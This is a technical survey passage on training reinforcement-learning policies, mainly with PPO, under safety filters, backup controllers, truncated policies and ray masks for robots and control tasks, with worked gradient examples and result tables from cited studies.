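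Penalties worked less well in a harder setting. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of simulated robots with Yang and colleagues' method and tested them without a filter. Single robots collided in at most 4% of episodes. When three robots controlled their acceleration among four obstacles and each sensed only its surroundings, they collided in 44% of episodes, and just 11% of the robots reached their goals.

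Gadipudi and colleagues point out that a filter keeps near-collisions out of the training data, so the policy is not trained on the states where it will need to act safely without the filter. They generate such states artificially, use the filter to correct the actions of a simple goal-seeking controller in those states, and train the policy to imitate the corrected actions. Combined with an off-policy algorithm that learns only from executed actions, this produced no collisions in 1,800 test episodes with local sensing. A loss on the policy's mean could also be evaluated at artificial states, but they did not test that with PPO.

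Another option is to phase the filter out during training. In *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), a policy trained with a permanent filter learned to reach its goal but not to avoid obstacles. When the filter was gradually faded out, the policy eventually earned the maximum reward without the filter. Fading removes the safety guarantee before training ends, so this method should be used in simulation.

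### The policy has to see the limit

A penalty can teach a policy to avoid corrections selectively only if the policy's observations show where the limit is. If an obstacle may be to the left or right of a robot's hand and the observations don't show which, the policy can only become more cautious in both cases.

Mohnot and colleagues tested this by further training two existing humanoid controllers, TWIST2 and SONIC, with a safety filter. In some versions, the policy also received a short description of the nearest constraint, including its distance and the direction in which an action would violate it. The table gives the share of time each version spent violating constraints in newly generated scenes, with the filter on.

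| Further training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 19.3% | 14.2% |
| Filter and penalties | 15.5% | 13.4% |
| Filter and constraint observations | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| Filter, both, and a history of corrections | 1.7% | 11.3% |

For TWIST2, the observations helped far more than the penalties. Penalties without observations also increased the tracking error from 3.8 to 5.5 cm, which is consistent with the policy becoming cautious everywhere. For SONIC, the differences were small.

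On a real humanoid reaching towards a ball, operators had to stop five of ten trials with TWIST2, a controller trained without the filter, because the robot thrashed violently. The full method completed all ten trials. The two methods differed in several ways, so the comparison does not measure the benefit of the penalties alone.

### Four tasks with A2C and TD3

Markgraf and colleagues tested four penalty weights on the tasks from the previous section. The returns below are for the design with the safety layer in the environment and a squared penalty in the reward.

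| Algorithm and task | w = 0 | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, pendulum | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| A2C, quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.5 | −52.8 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| A2C, navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
| A2C, battery and heat pump | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |
| TD3, pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
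| TD3, quadrotor | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| TD3, navigation | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| TD3, battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |

The penalty helped most where the unpenalised policy relied heavily on the safety layer and the best actions were safe, as with A2C on the pendulum and quadrotor. TD3 on the pendulum already triggered almost no corrections, so the penalty only lowered the return. On the battery task, w = 1 reduced TD3's corrections from 17 per episode to none, but the return also fell.

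In the navigation task, an obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, and the shortest safe path runs close to it. Even the smallest penalty weight slightly lowered A2C's return. Larger weights raised the number of corrections per episode from 57 to as many as 100, although the penalty is meant to reduce them. This may be because the robot got stuck in front of an obstacle and needed a correction at every remaining step.

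With A2C, the loss on the mean worked well on the pendulum but poorly on the quadrotor. On the pendulum it reached between −7.1 and −8.0 at every weight, much better than the reward penalty and far less sensitive to w. On the quadrotor it reached −58.6 at best, and the safety layer still corrected nearly every step. This may be because the loss pushes the mean only as far as the boundary of the safe set, while the best actions lie inside. But the pendulum's best actions also lie inside, so this cannot fully explain the quadrotor result. For A2C on the battery task, the published figures for this loss are identical to those for TD3, which suggests a copying error.

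For TD3 with gradients through the layer, both remedies fixed most of the convergence failures. The table gives the best return over the four weights.

| Task | No remedy | Loss on the action | Penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

The loss did better in navigation, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary, and the penalty critic did better elsewhere. Choosing the best of four weights after testing makes both methods look better than they are. Unlike differentiating through the layer, a reward penalty added no measurable computing time. For PPO, the reward penalty and the loss on the mean are the practical choices.

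### Adapting the weight during training

Since the best weight depends on the exploration noise, it can make sense to adjust w during training. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple rule for a different kind of penalty. Applied to corrections, it would update the weight after each batch by

w ← clip( w + η(c − c*), 0, w_max ),

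where c is the batch's mean squared correction, c* the tolerated level and η a small step size. In the running example with a standard deviation of 0.5, a tolerance of 0.05 leads to w ≈ 3.7 and a mean of 0.74.

The tolerance must be above zero because a Gaussian policy always produces some corrections here, so with zero tolerance w would rise to the cap. A fixed tolerance also becomes too lenient as the noise shrinks. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same tolerance of 0.05 allows a mean of 1.2, at which the layer corrects 98% of proposals. Setting a target for the share of proposals corrected avoids this problem, because a target of 30% keeps the mean about half a standard deviation below the limit at any noise level.

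*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reacts faster by multiplying its penalty factor by a constant, up to a cap, whenever violations exceed a threshold. *CSPO* (2026) warns that augmented Lagrangian methods, which use one parameter as both the penalty and the step size for a second weight, can make that weight grow rapidly and oscillate. These methods address constraint violations or numerical errors, not corrections by a safety layer. For PPO with a projection, fixed weights have better experimental support.

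### Choosing the weight

The following procedure assumes a reward penalty and a safety layer that stays on after training.

1. Divide each action component by its actuator's range before computing the penalty. Otherwise, switching a thrust from newtons to kilonewtons would change the effect of w by a factor of a million. If the reward scale changes, scale w with it. Mohnot and colleagues transferred their weights from TWIST2 to SONIC by multiplying them by the ratio of average returns.
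2. Train once with w = 0 and the layer on. If the return is good and corrections are rare, keep w = 0.
3. Otherwise, choose a first weight that makes the average penalty about a tenth of the average reward's size early in training. In the running example, the mean squared correction starts at 0.09 and the average reward at 0.75, which gives w ≈ 0.8.
4. Train with a tenth of this weight, the weight itself and ten times the weight, with at least five seeds each. Compare the returns with the layer on, the exploration noise off and the penalty left out of the total.
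5. Among the weights whose returns are too close to separate, take the largest. In the simulated drone experiment this would be w = 10, which halved the jerkiness compared with w = 1.
6. If every weight lowers the return, the best actions probably lie on the limit. Try the loss on the mean, and go back to w = 0 if that does not help.
7. Run the chosen policy in simulation with the layer off. A sharp drop in return means that a failure of the layer would also disable the controller, which may justify a larger weight or an independent backup.

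## When a backup controller replaces the action or takes over for several steps

When safety is at risk, some safety layers execute a backup controller's action, such as full braking in a car, instead of searching for the closest safe action. The backup may stay in control for one step or many. The correct PPO update then depends on what triggers the backup.

An action-triggered layer checks the proposed action u. In the simplest version, which Krasowski and colleagues call action replacement, the layer executes u if it passes the check and otherwise executes a replacement that depends only on the state. A state-triggered layer hands control to the backup controller whenever the state leaves a chosen region, for instance when a walking robot tilts too far, regardless of what the policy proposes.

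### Action triggers: keep the score

With an action trigger, the policy influences how often the backup acts. Let q be the probability that the policy proposes an unsafe action, and R_b the reward that the backup's action earns. In a one-step problem the expected reward is

J = ∫ π(u | s) R(u) du + q R_b,

where the integral covers the safe proposals. The gradient of the second term is R_b ∇q. As with the total probability of a correction earlier, ∇q is the integral of π(u | s) ∇log π(u | s) over the unsafe proposals, so R_b ∇q is the average contribution of the replaced steps when the program scores the proposed action. A program that discards those steps loses this term.

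In the running example, every unsafe proposal leads to the executed action 1.0, so the projection is also a backup controller with a fixed action. Raising the mean increases q at a rate of 0.78, and a replaced step has an advantage of 0.25, so the replaced steps contribute 0.20 to the gradient for the mean. Dropping them lowers that gradient from 0.58 to 0.38. If the program averages over only the remaining steps, the gradient for the mean becomes 0.66, but the gradient for the standard deviation becomes −0.74 instead of −0.39, so exploration shrinks almost twice as fast as it should.

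The error can also reverse the update. The table varies the backup's action and assumes a perfect critic. Both gradients are averages over all steps.

| Backup action | Correct gradient for the mean | Gradient without replaced steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

With a backup action of 0, a proposal just above the limit earns 0 and one just below it earns almost 1. The policy's mean should therefore be well below the limit, and with the standard deviation fixed at 0.5, the best mean is about 0.74. Discarding the replaced steps leaves their zero rewards out of the update, so the mean rises instead.

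Like the constant correction penalty described earlier, this drop in reward gives the policy almost no learning signal when its proposed action is far beyond the limit. When the action has several components, a projection preserves more information about the proposed action than a backup does.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained PPO with an action-triggered backup on a pendulum that had to stay within one radian of upright. At each step, the safety layer simulated the proposed action and then up to 100 steps of the backup controller, and replaced the action if the simulated pendulum exceeded the limit. Over ten random seeds, PPO reached an average return of 988 out of 1,000 when the program stored the proposed action, and the trained policies did equally well with the layer switched off. The discount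 factor was zero in these runs, so PPO optimised only the immediate reward.

Their spacecraft docking tasks show how dependent a policy can become on the backup. In the two-dimensional task, policies trained with the backup docked successfully in 92% of tests with it and 34% without it. A small penalty for each intervention changed the rates to 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, the penalty raised success from 50% to 89% with the backup and from 44% to 92% without it.

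Hamilton and colleagues also compared backup controllers with filters that make a minimal correction, and tested the trained policies without any safety layer. Policies trained with minimal corrections succeeded early but then needed more samples to improve. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that backup controllers intervene only at the last moment, which leaves the policy more freedom to explore. A layer that hides more from the policy each time it intervenes can therefore produce better training data if it intervenes less often.

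### State triggers: the steps can be masked

When the state alone triggers the backup, the probability density of a whole trajectory is a product of three kinds of factors: π(u | s) for each step inside the region, the backup's action distribution for each step outside it, and the system's transition probabilities. Only the first kind contains θ. Differentiating the logarithm of the product gives

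∇log p(trajectory) = Σ ∇log π(uₜ | sₜ), summed over the steps inside the region.

Multiplying the scores by the return and averaging gives the policy gradient. The backup's steps contribute rewards but no scores, so the program can mask them, leaving them out of the policy loss. This result is the central theorem of Daneshmand and colleagues, whose method, SafeExplorer, builds on PPO. It also holds for deterministic backups because the calculation never evaluates the backup's density.

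Masking is optional if the program still samples a proposal u at each of these steps and stores it without executing it. The advantage then does not depend on u, and the score of u averages zero, so the step adds noise but no bias to the gradient at the start of each PPO cycle. Daneshmand and colleagues call this rule biased in PPO. Their objection does apply if the program stores the backup's action instead, because that action did not come from the policy and its score does not average zero. Storing the proposal and keeping its score is therefore correct for both triggers, and masking removes unnecessary noise when the trigger is the state.

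The proof also covers a backup that takes over at random, as long as the probability depends only on the state. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses such a gate and notes that the policy learns nothing from the steps on which it was overruled, so it can remain unreliable in the states that cause most interventions. A common remedy is an extra loss that trains the policy to imitate the intervening controller. In *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018) trained a drone using human interventions, in simulation and in real flights, and substantially reduced how often a human had to step in. A human supervisor counts as a state trigger only if the decision to intervene does not depend on the action the policy is about to take.

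### Projection is not a special case of masking

Daneshmand and colleagues write in their discussion of related work that their setting includes single-step projection as one instance, but the running example contradicts this. The example has only one state. If that state is inside the region, the policy acts alone, without a safety layer. If it is outside, the program masks every step and the gradient is zero, whereas the correct gradient with the projection is 0.58.

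The theorem requires the executed action outside the region to be independent of θ, but a projected action depends on θ through the policy's proposal. The paper's appendix excludes action-triggered shields for this reason. The remark is true only in states where the projection gives the same result for every proposal. The car traveling at 20 m/s, 40 m from the wall, is in such a state because full braking is its only safe action.

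### An unsafe proposal that starts a long takeover

Many layers combine both kinds of trigger. An unsafe proposal at step T starts the takeover, and the backup stays in control for k steps, until the state is back in a chosen region. The policy chose the proposal at step T, so the proposal's score stays in the update. The policy's outputs during the next k − 1 steps have no effect, so the program can mask those steps. The proof is the same as for a state trigger, except that the state includes a flag for which controller is in control.

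This applies only if new proposals do not affect when the takeover ends. If the layer checks a new proposal at every step and returns control as soon as one is safe, as in Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, every step is action-triggered and every score stays in the gradient.

The advantage of the triggering proposal should cover the whole takeover:

δ_T = r_T + γ r_{T+1} + … + γᵏ⁻¹ r_{T+k−1} + γᵏ V(s_{T+k}) − V(s_T).

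Suppose the critic predicts a value of 10 both before and after a 20-step takeover that earns no reward. With γ = 0.99, δ_T is 0.99²⁰ × 10 − 10 ≈ −1.8, so PPO makes the proposal less likely. A program that masks all the steps from T onward would discard this training signal.

The formula uses the critic only in states where the policy is in control. This matters because the same position and speed can have a different value when the backup is in control. A critic that also trains on the takeover steps needs the flag as an input.

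Generalised advantage estimation then adds the next advantage, Â_{T+k}, multiplied by γᵏλ if the takeover counts as one step or (γλ)ᵏ if it counts as k. For a takeover of 159 steps with λ = 0.95, these factors are 0.19 and 0.00006. Counting every step therefore makes the estimate depend almost entirely on the critic's prediction for the state after the takeover. Daneshmand and colleagues count every step, arguing that after a long takeover the state depends on where the backup controller left the system, not on the policy's last action.

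Another option is to end the trajectory when the backup controller takes over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) keeps the policy's overruled action, gives it a reward of −1 and treats the next state as the end of the episode. The backup controller still brings the real system to safety, but PPO does not train on the steps it takes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes the same treatment of unrecoverable actions.

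Cutting the trajectory simplifies the estimates but changes the objective. In the running example, the best mean is 0.45 when every unsafe proposal receives a reward of −1, compared with 0.74 when a backup executes 0 instead. The backup's actions never enter the policy update in Wagener and colleagues' method, so Daneshmand and colleagues are mistaken to list it among those that train on mixed data without correcting the bias. Wagener and colleagues prove bounds on the safety and return of the resulting policy, and in their simulated robotics tasks PPO had far fewer unsafe training episodes than standard constrained methods.

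The trigger compares the estimated risk of failure under the policy's proposed action with the estimated risk under the backup's action. The backup intervenes only if the proposed action is riskier by more than a threshold, so the policy stays in control in states where the backup could not prevent a failure either.

### Why importance weighting fails

A standard way to learn from another controller's actions is to weight each one by π(a | s)/μ(a | s), where μ is the density under the controller that chose it. A deterministic backup has no such density, so the weight is undefined and clipping does not help.

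Adding a little noise to the backup makes the weights finite but useless. With the running example's policy and a backup that samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01, the weight at the backup's mean action is about 0.004. But the weights must average 1, so nearly all of that average comes from actions the backup almost never takes.

The weighted estimate is also generally biased for the return that the policy and backup earn together, even with a random backup. This is because the weighted steps estimate how the return would change if the policy acted outside the region, but the backup acts there instead.

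Daneshmand and colleagues measured the effect with backups that sampled their actions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the weights left an effective sample size of at most 0.5% of the backup's steps, and the gradient's variance was up to 8 trillion times that of the masked gradient. On Ant, a four-legged task, training with weights clipped at 10 gave a reward of 793, compared with 1,325 for masking. On a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot, the reward was 4,884 with clipped weights and 5,243 with masking. On HalfCheetah, the two methods were too close to separate.

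### How SafeExplorer trains

SafeExplorer defines its safe region by the distance from an upright pose, calculated from the robot's height and tilt. When the robot leaves this region, a fixed recovery controller takes over until the robot is back inside. The region starts small and grows steadily during training, so the policy controls the robot in a wider range of poses.

Each PPO update makes three changes:

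1. The policy loss includes only steps inside the region, but the advantages use the whole trajectory. The program divides by the number of included steps, which is random and causes a relative bias of only about 0.0001 to 0.001. Dividing by the full batch size would remove it.
2. The critic's target for the first state outside the region comes from the recovery that followed. Recovery steps earn no reward during training, so a recovery of k steps gives the target γᵏV(s′), where s′ is the state on re-entry. If the robot falls, the target is the discounted reward of the final step. These targets are exact, apart from the critic's error at s′, if the system and the controller are deterministic. The program writes matching values at every later recovery step, which keeps the critic's own guesses there out of the calculation.
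3. An extra loss raises the probability of the recovery controller's actions, but only for recoveries that succeeded. Imitating a failed recovery would teach the policy how to fall. This loss is not part of the unbiased gradient, and it has a small weight of 0.001.

The second change also reduces the value more when recoveries last longer. HalfCheetah recoveries lasted about five steps on average, which multiplies the value by 0.95. Ant recoveries lasted 159 steps, which multiplies it by 0.20.

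### Results on three locomotion tasks

Daneshmand and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds, for 8 million steps on HalfCheetah and Ant and 16 million on Go1. The recovery controllers were trained with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm, and acted deterministically. The table gives the average number of falls during training and the final reward on Ant. During recoveries, the method in the second row stores the actions that the policy proposed but that were not executed. This rule comes from *Recovery RL* (2020), which used it with an off-policy algorithm.

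| Method | HalfCheetah falls | Go1 falls | Ant falls | Ant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without recovery | 3,899 | 17,458 | 37,600 | 259 |
| PPO, storing unused proposals | 1,298 | 1,753 | 51,987 | 76 |
| CPO | 17 | 37,364 | 838 | 1,153 |
| PPO with a Lagrangian penalty | 9 | 12,859 | 3,586 | 1,530 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 830 | 866 | 2,698 |

SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, Ant and Go1, respectively. PPO is a weak comparison for safety on HalfCheetah, where both constrained methods fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer but earned less reward, about 2,750 compared with SafeExplorer's 3,855. On Ant, CPO fell as rarely as SafeExplorer but earned less than half as much reward. SafeExplorer clearly led on both falls and reward only on Go1.

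Ant is the most informative task because its recovery controller is unreliable. About 8.7% of its interventions ended in a fall, compared with 0.21% on HalfCheetah. SafeExplorer still passed the success threshold of 2,250 on all ten seeds, while none of the five baselines passed it on any seed. In separate runs with a larger safe region, SafeExplorer's policy still reached a reward of 3,124 when the recovery controller was switched off after training. The Go1 policy still partly depended on recovery, and its reward was about 11% lower without it.

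### Which part of the method matters

The masked gradient alone does not explain the Ant result. The next table separates the components, listing reward first and falls second. The first row comes from five seeds and the others from ten.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking only | 1,982 / 306 | 222 / 50,011 | 4,374 / 972 |
| Masking and critic target | 2,608 / 243 | 460 / 30,321 | 4,641 / 1,436 |
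| Masking and imitation | 4,278 / 72 | 2,866 / 662 | 5,049 / 626 |
| All three | 3,855 / 15 | 2,698 / 866 | 5,509 / 830 |

On Ant, masking alone did no better than PPO without recovery. Adding imitation of successful recoveries raised the reward more than tenfold. The special critic target added little once imitation was present, so an engineer could reasonably start with masking and imitation and keep the ordinary critic.

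The mask is still necessary if the program stores the backup's actions. When Daneshmand and colleagues removed it from the version with imitation, the reward on Go1 dropped from 5,049 to 86, and the number of falls rose from 626 to more than 100,000. Recovery actions are very unlikely under the policy, so a small change in the policy can greatly change their importance ratios.

Another unmasked version trained normally and earned the highest reward on Go1, 6,004, though with 2,844 falls. It stored the recovery action with the log-probability of the policy's own proposal, which produces the mixed ratio described earlier. That ratio is close to zero for most recovery steps, and so is their gradient. This version probably worked because the error accidentally masked most of those steps, so its success is not evidence that storing the backup's action is safe.

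### The recovery controller has to exist and work

The fall counts above exclude falls from training the recovery controllers, which numbered 168 for HalfCheetah, 17,723 for Ant and 5,469 for Go1. Counting all of these falls against a single training run shrinks the reduction compared with PPO to factors of 21, 2.0 and 2.8, respectively. Dividing them among 40 runs that share the same controller gives factors of 200, 29 and 18.

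A poor backup controller is worse than having no backup. Daneshmand and colleagues tested this on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, by starting each controller from 200 states in which the robot was about to fall. They then used the same controllers in training, with ten seeds each.

| Falls the controller prevented in the test | Falls during training | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No controller (PPO) | 37,954 | 848 |
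| 97% | 9,634 | 636 |
| 72% | 120,080 | 29 |
| 58% | 115,608 | 30 |

Even the best controller lowered the reward by a quarter. The two weaker ones tripled the number of falls and prevented the policy from learning the task. The test doesn't require training on the task, so engineers can run it before choosing a controller.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy learned from existing data or in a simulator, and falls back on it when a learned probabilistic model of the dynamics predicts danger. Using such a policy makes a backup easier to obtain, but the method also has to learn the dynamics model.

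All the SafeExplorer results come from simulation. The 8 million steps on HalfCheetah or Ant would take about 111 hours of continuous operation on a real robot, and an engineer would also have to design the safe region by hand for each robot. *Recovery RL* includes an experiment on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Its method achieved about three times as many task successes per constraint violation as earlier methods, but it used off-policy learning, so the experiment does not test PPO's masked update on hardware.

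## Using a safe action distribution instead of a projection

An engineer can build a policy that samples only safe actions instead of correcting unsafe ones afterwards. The executed action then has an ordinary probability density, whereas a projection concentrates probability on the boundary of the safe set. The training code can therefore record the executed action and compute the importance ratio from it, provided it uses the density of the restricted policy rather than the original Gaussian.

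### Truncating the policy

A truncated policy has zero density outside the safe set and a rescaled density inside it:

π_safe(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z(s), where Z(s) = ∫ π(u | s) du over the safe set.

The normalising constant Z is the probability that a sample from the Gaussian is safe, which is 0.579 in the running example. The simplest way to sample from the truncated policy is to draw from the Gaussian until an action is safe, so any program that redraws unsafe actions has a truncated policy, even if unintentionally. Storing the rejected first proposal does not avoid Z, because the replacement action also comes from the policy and depends on θ, so the filtered-environment argument does not apply.

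Z also depends on θ, so it belongs in the importance ratio. Suppose the system executes 0.7 and the normal distribution's mean then moves from 0.9 to 1.0. The normal density at 0.7 falls to 0.90 times its old value, but Z falls from 0.579 to 0.500. The correct ratio is 0.90 × 0.579/0.500 ≈ 1.05, so the action has become more likely. This happens because raising the mean shifts probability from lower actions towards the limit, and 0.7 is above the truncated policy's old average of 0.56.

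The score changes sign in the same way:

∇log π_safe(a | s) = ∇log π(a | s) − ∇log Z(s).

For the action 0.7, the score with respect to the mean is −0.8 without the last term and 0.55 with it.

The harm from omitting the normalizing constant Z depends on the critic. ∇log Z is the same for every action in a state, so it cancels on average if the advantages average zero. With a perfect critic, the first gradient for the mean is 0.41 with or without the constant. With a baseline of 0, omitting the constant makes this gradient −0.35, and the policy moves away from the higher reward. Later in the PPO cycle, the probability ratios are wrong even with a perfect critic. Once the mean has reached 1.0, they average 0.86 instead of 1, which also changes which samples PPO clips.

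Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, tested the constant with PPO and soft actor-critic on two navigation tasks and a quadrotor, with ten runs per setting. In both navigation tasks, policies that used the original Gaussian density hardly learned. On the quadrotor with PPO, using box-shaped safe sets with the exact constant gave the highest return, while training with the same sets but without the constant failed after some initial progress. But for more general safe sets on that task, leaving the constant out did slightly better than approximating it.

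Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff give two reasons for the failures: the gradient can point the wrong way, and it can become too small because many sampled actions are improbable under the original Gaussian. The second reason does not fit PPO well, because a Gaussian's score grows with the distance from its mean.

### The constant in several dimensions

Like the total probability of a correction, Z is easy to compute when the safe set is a box and the action components are sampled independently. Z is then a product of differences between cumulative normal probabilities. For a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities, the computation needed to integrate accurately by numerical methods grows exponentially with the number of action components.

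Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff replace the polytope with a box when they compute Z. Finding the smallest box around the polytope takes two linear programs per action component, and finding a large box inside it takes one cone program. On 6,000 random test cases with two to six components, a weighted average of the two estimates was the most accurate. In training, the outer box often gave the highest returns, despite being the least accurate above two dimensions. Stolz and colleagues suspect that the other estimates become numerically unstable when Z is close to zero.

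Sampling offers another route, because

Z_new / Z_old = E[ π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s) ],

where the average runs over safe actions sampled from the old policy. A program can draw extra safe actions in each recorded state, without executing them, and differentiate this average directly.

Drawing actions until one is safe can take many attempts, about 31,600 on average in the running example with a mean of 3. A random walk inside the safe set avoids this. At each step, it picks a random direction and samples a new point on the line through the current point in that direction. The number of steps needed grows with the cube of the number of action components, so Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff try 100 ordinary draws first and start the walk only if none is safe.

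Truncation also works when the safe set consists of separate pieces, such as steering left or right around an obstacle. The policy first picks piece i with probability wᵢ = Zᵢ/Z and then samples within it. The entropy is

−Σ wᵢ log wᵢ + Σ wᵢHᵢ,

where Hᵢ is the entropy within piece i. The published formula omits the weights in the second sum. For a uniform distribution on an interval of length 1, cut into two halves, it gives −0.69 instead of the correct value, 0.

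After training, engineers often execute the most probable action instead of sampling. For a truncated Gaussian with independent components, the most probable action is the safe action that minimises Σ((aᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)², which is a projection of the mean with weights 1/σᵢ². The running example's policy would then execute 0.9, although its actions averaged 0.56 during training.

### Mapping a simple set onto the safe set

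In this construction, the policy samples a latent action v from a simple box or ball, and an invertible function f turns it into a safe action, a = f(s, v). Where f stretches the space, it thins out the probability, so the density needs a correction:

log π(a | s) = log p(v | s) − log |det ∂f/∂v|.

For example, suppose the actuator in the running example can only deliver actions from −2 to 2, so the safe set runs from −2 to 1. The function a = f(v) = −0.5 + 1.5 tanh(v) maps every real number into this interval. A latent action of v = 1 becomes a = 0.64, where the slope of f is 0.63, so the density of a is the density of v divided by 0.63. If v is normal with standard deviation 0.5 and the policy update moves its mean from 0.5 to 0.6, the old and new densities of a contain the same slope factor. The factor cancels, so the ratio is 1.20 whether the program computes it from v or from a. Storing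 v is simpler because the program never has to invert f.

The Jacobian term does not cancel if f changes between data collection and the update, for example if f is a network trained alongside the policy. The program then has to store a, find the latent action that the new f maps to a, and keep both determinants. An entropy bonus on the executed action also needs the term, because the average of log |det ∂f/∂v| depends on the policy's distribution over v. The KL divergence between the old and new policies, which some programs use to stop updates early, is the same for v and a.

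*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2024) constructs such maps by hand for boxes, balls and ellipsoids and applies one map per constraint in sequence. Only the last constraint is then guaranteed to hold. For example, if an action must lie both between 0 and 1 and between 0.5 and 2, squashing it into the first interval and then into the second with a scaled tanh gives values between 1.25 and 1.82. These all violate the first constraint, although actions from 0.5 to 1 satisfy both. When constraints overlap, building one map onto their intersection is safer.

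For more complicated sets, *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) trains a normalising flow, an invertible neural network, on samples of valid actions and combines it with DDPG. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) notes that such flows could also work with PPO because their log-probabilities are computable. If the flow is fully trained before PPO starts, its Jacobian cancels in PPO's probability ratio. But a trained flow only approximates the safe set, so its output still needs a check or a projection.

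Geiger and Straehle (2022) point out in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* that an invertible map cannot leave every safe action unchanged and also move unsafe actions into the safe set, because two proposed actions would then map to the same action. They allow maps that are invertible only on separate pieces of the action space, and compute the density of a safe action a by summing the densities of all proposals that map to it, each multiplied by its own Jacobian factor. When these factors differ, they do not cancel in PPO's probability ratio. PPO can avoid the sum by storing the proposed action and treating the map as part of the environment.

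### Scaling along rays

A ray mask draws a line from a centre c of the safe set through the proposed action and shrinks the distance from the centre:

a = c + (λ_safe/λ_all)(u − c).

Here λ_safe is the distance from c to the edge of the safe set along that line, and λ_all is the distance from c to the edge of the actuator range. If actions range from −2 to 2 and the upper safety limit is 1, the centre c is −0.5, and the map multiplies distances to the right of c by 1.5/2.5 = 0.6.

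This also changes proposals that were already safe. To reduce the effect, Walter and colleagues replace the linear scaling with

a = c + λ_safe · tanh(λ_u/λ_safe)/tanh(λ_all/λ_safe) · d,

where λ_u is the distance from c to u and d is the unit vector in that direction.

| Proposed action | Projection | Linear rays | Rays with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
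| 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems*, use a related formula that starts from a fixed box with all components of v between −1 and 1. If the safe set contains every action c + x for which Fᵢᵀx ≤ gᵢ for all i, their gauge map is

a = c + v · max|vⱼ| / maxᵢ(Fᵢᵀv/gᵢ).

Suppose c = 0, the limit is a₁ + 2a₂ ≤ 2, and both components of a must lie between −2 and 2. For v = (0.5, 0.5), the numerator is 0.5 and the denominator is 0.75, so a = (0.33, 0.33). The latent action v is halfway from the centre of its box to the edge, and a is halfway from c to the limit. Tabas and Zhang take c from a linear controller they already know is safe, so the program does not have to search for a centre.

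Both maps are invertible for a convex safe set with c in its interior, so their Jacobians cancel in PPO. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the linear ray mask, showing that the score of the executed action equals the score of the proposed action. The map can therefore be implemented in an ordinary environment wrapper.

Proposals from a Gaussian policy still have to stay inside the box or actuator range. If the program clips proposals before mapping them, all the clipped ones pile up on the boundary of the safe set again. Applying a tanh before the map, instead of clipping, prevents this.

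### PPO on four tasks

*Excluding the Irrelevant* compared ray scaling, truncation and the generator mask, using PPO with ten random seeds. The generator mask applies to zonotopes, which are linear images of a box. It computes the action a = c + Gv from a vector v, where c is the zonotope's center and G is its generator matrix. The published score treats v as an unbounded Gaussian, but a is safe only if v stays in the box. Clipping v to the box makes that score inexact, but storing the unclipped v and using its ordinary score is still correct.

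Two of the tasks required stabilising quadrotors, and Seeker required reaching a goal behind an obstacle. In Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot had to keep ‖a‖ ≤ 1, which excludes about 92% of its action range. The table gives the average return after training. "Replacement" means the environment swaps each excluded action for a uniformly random allowed one.

| Method | Seeker | Planar quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker2D |
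|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a restriction | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Truncation | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not run |

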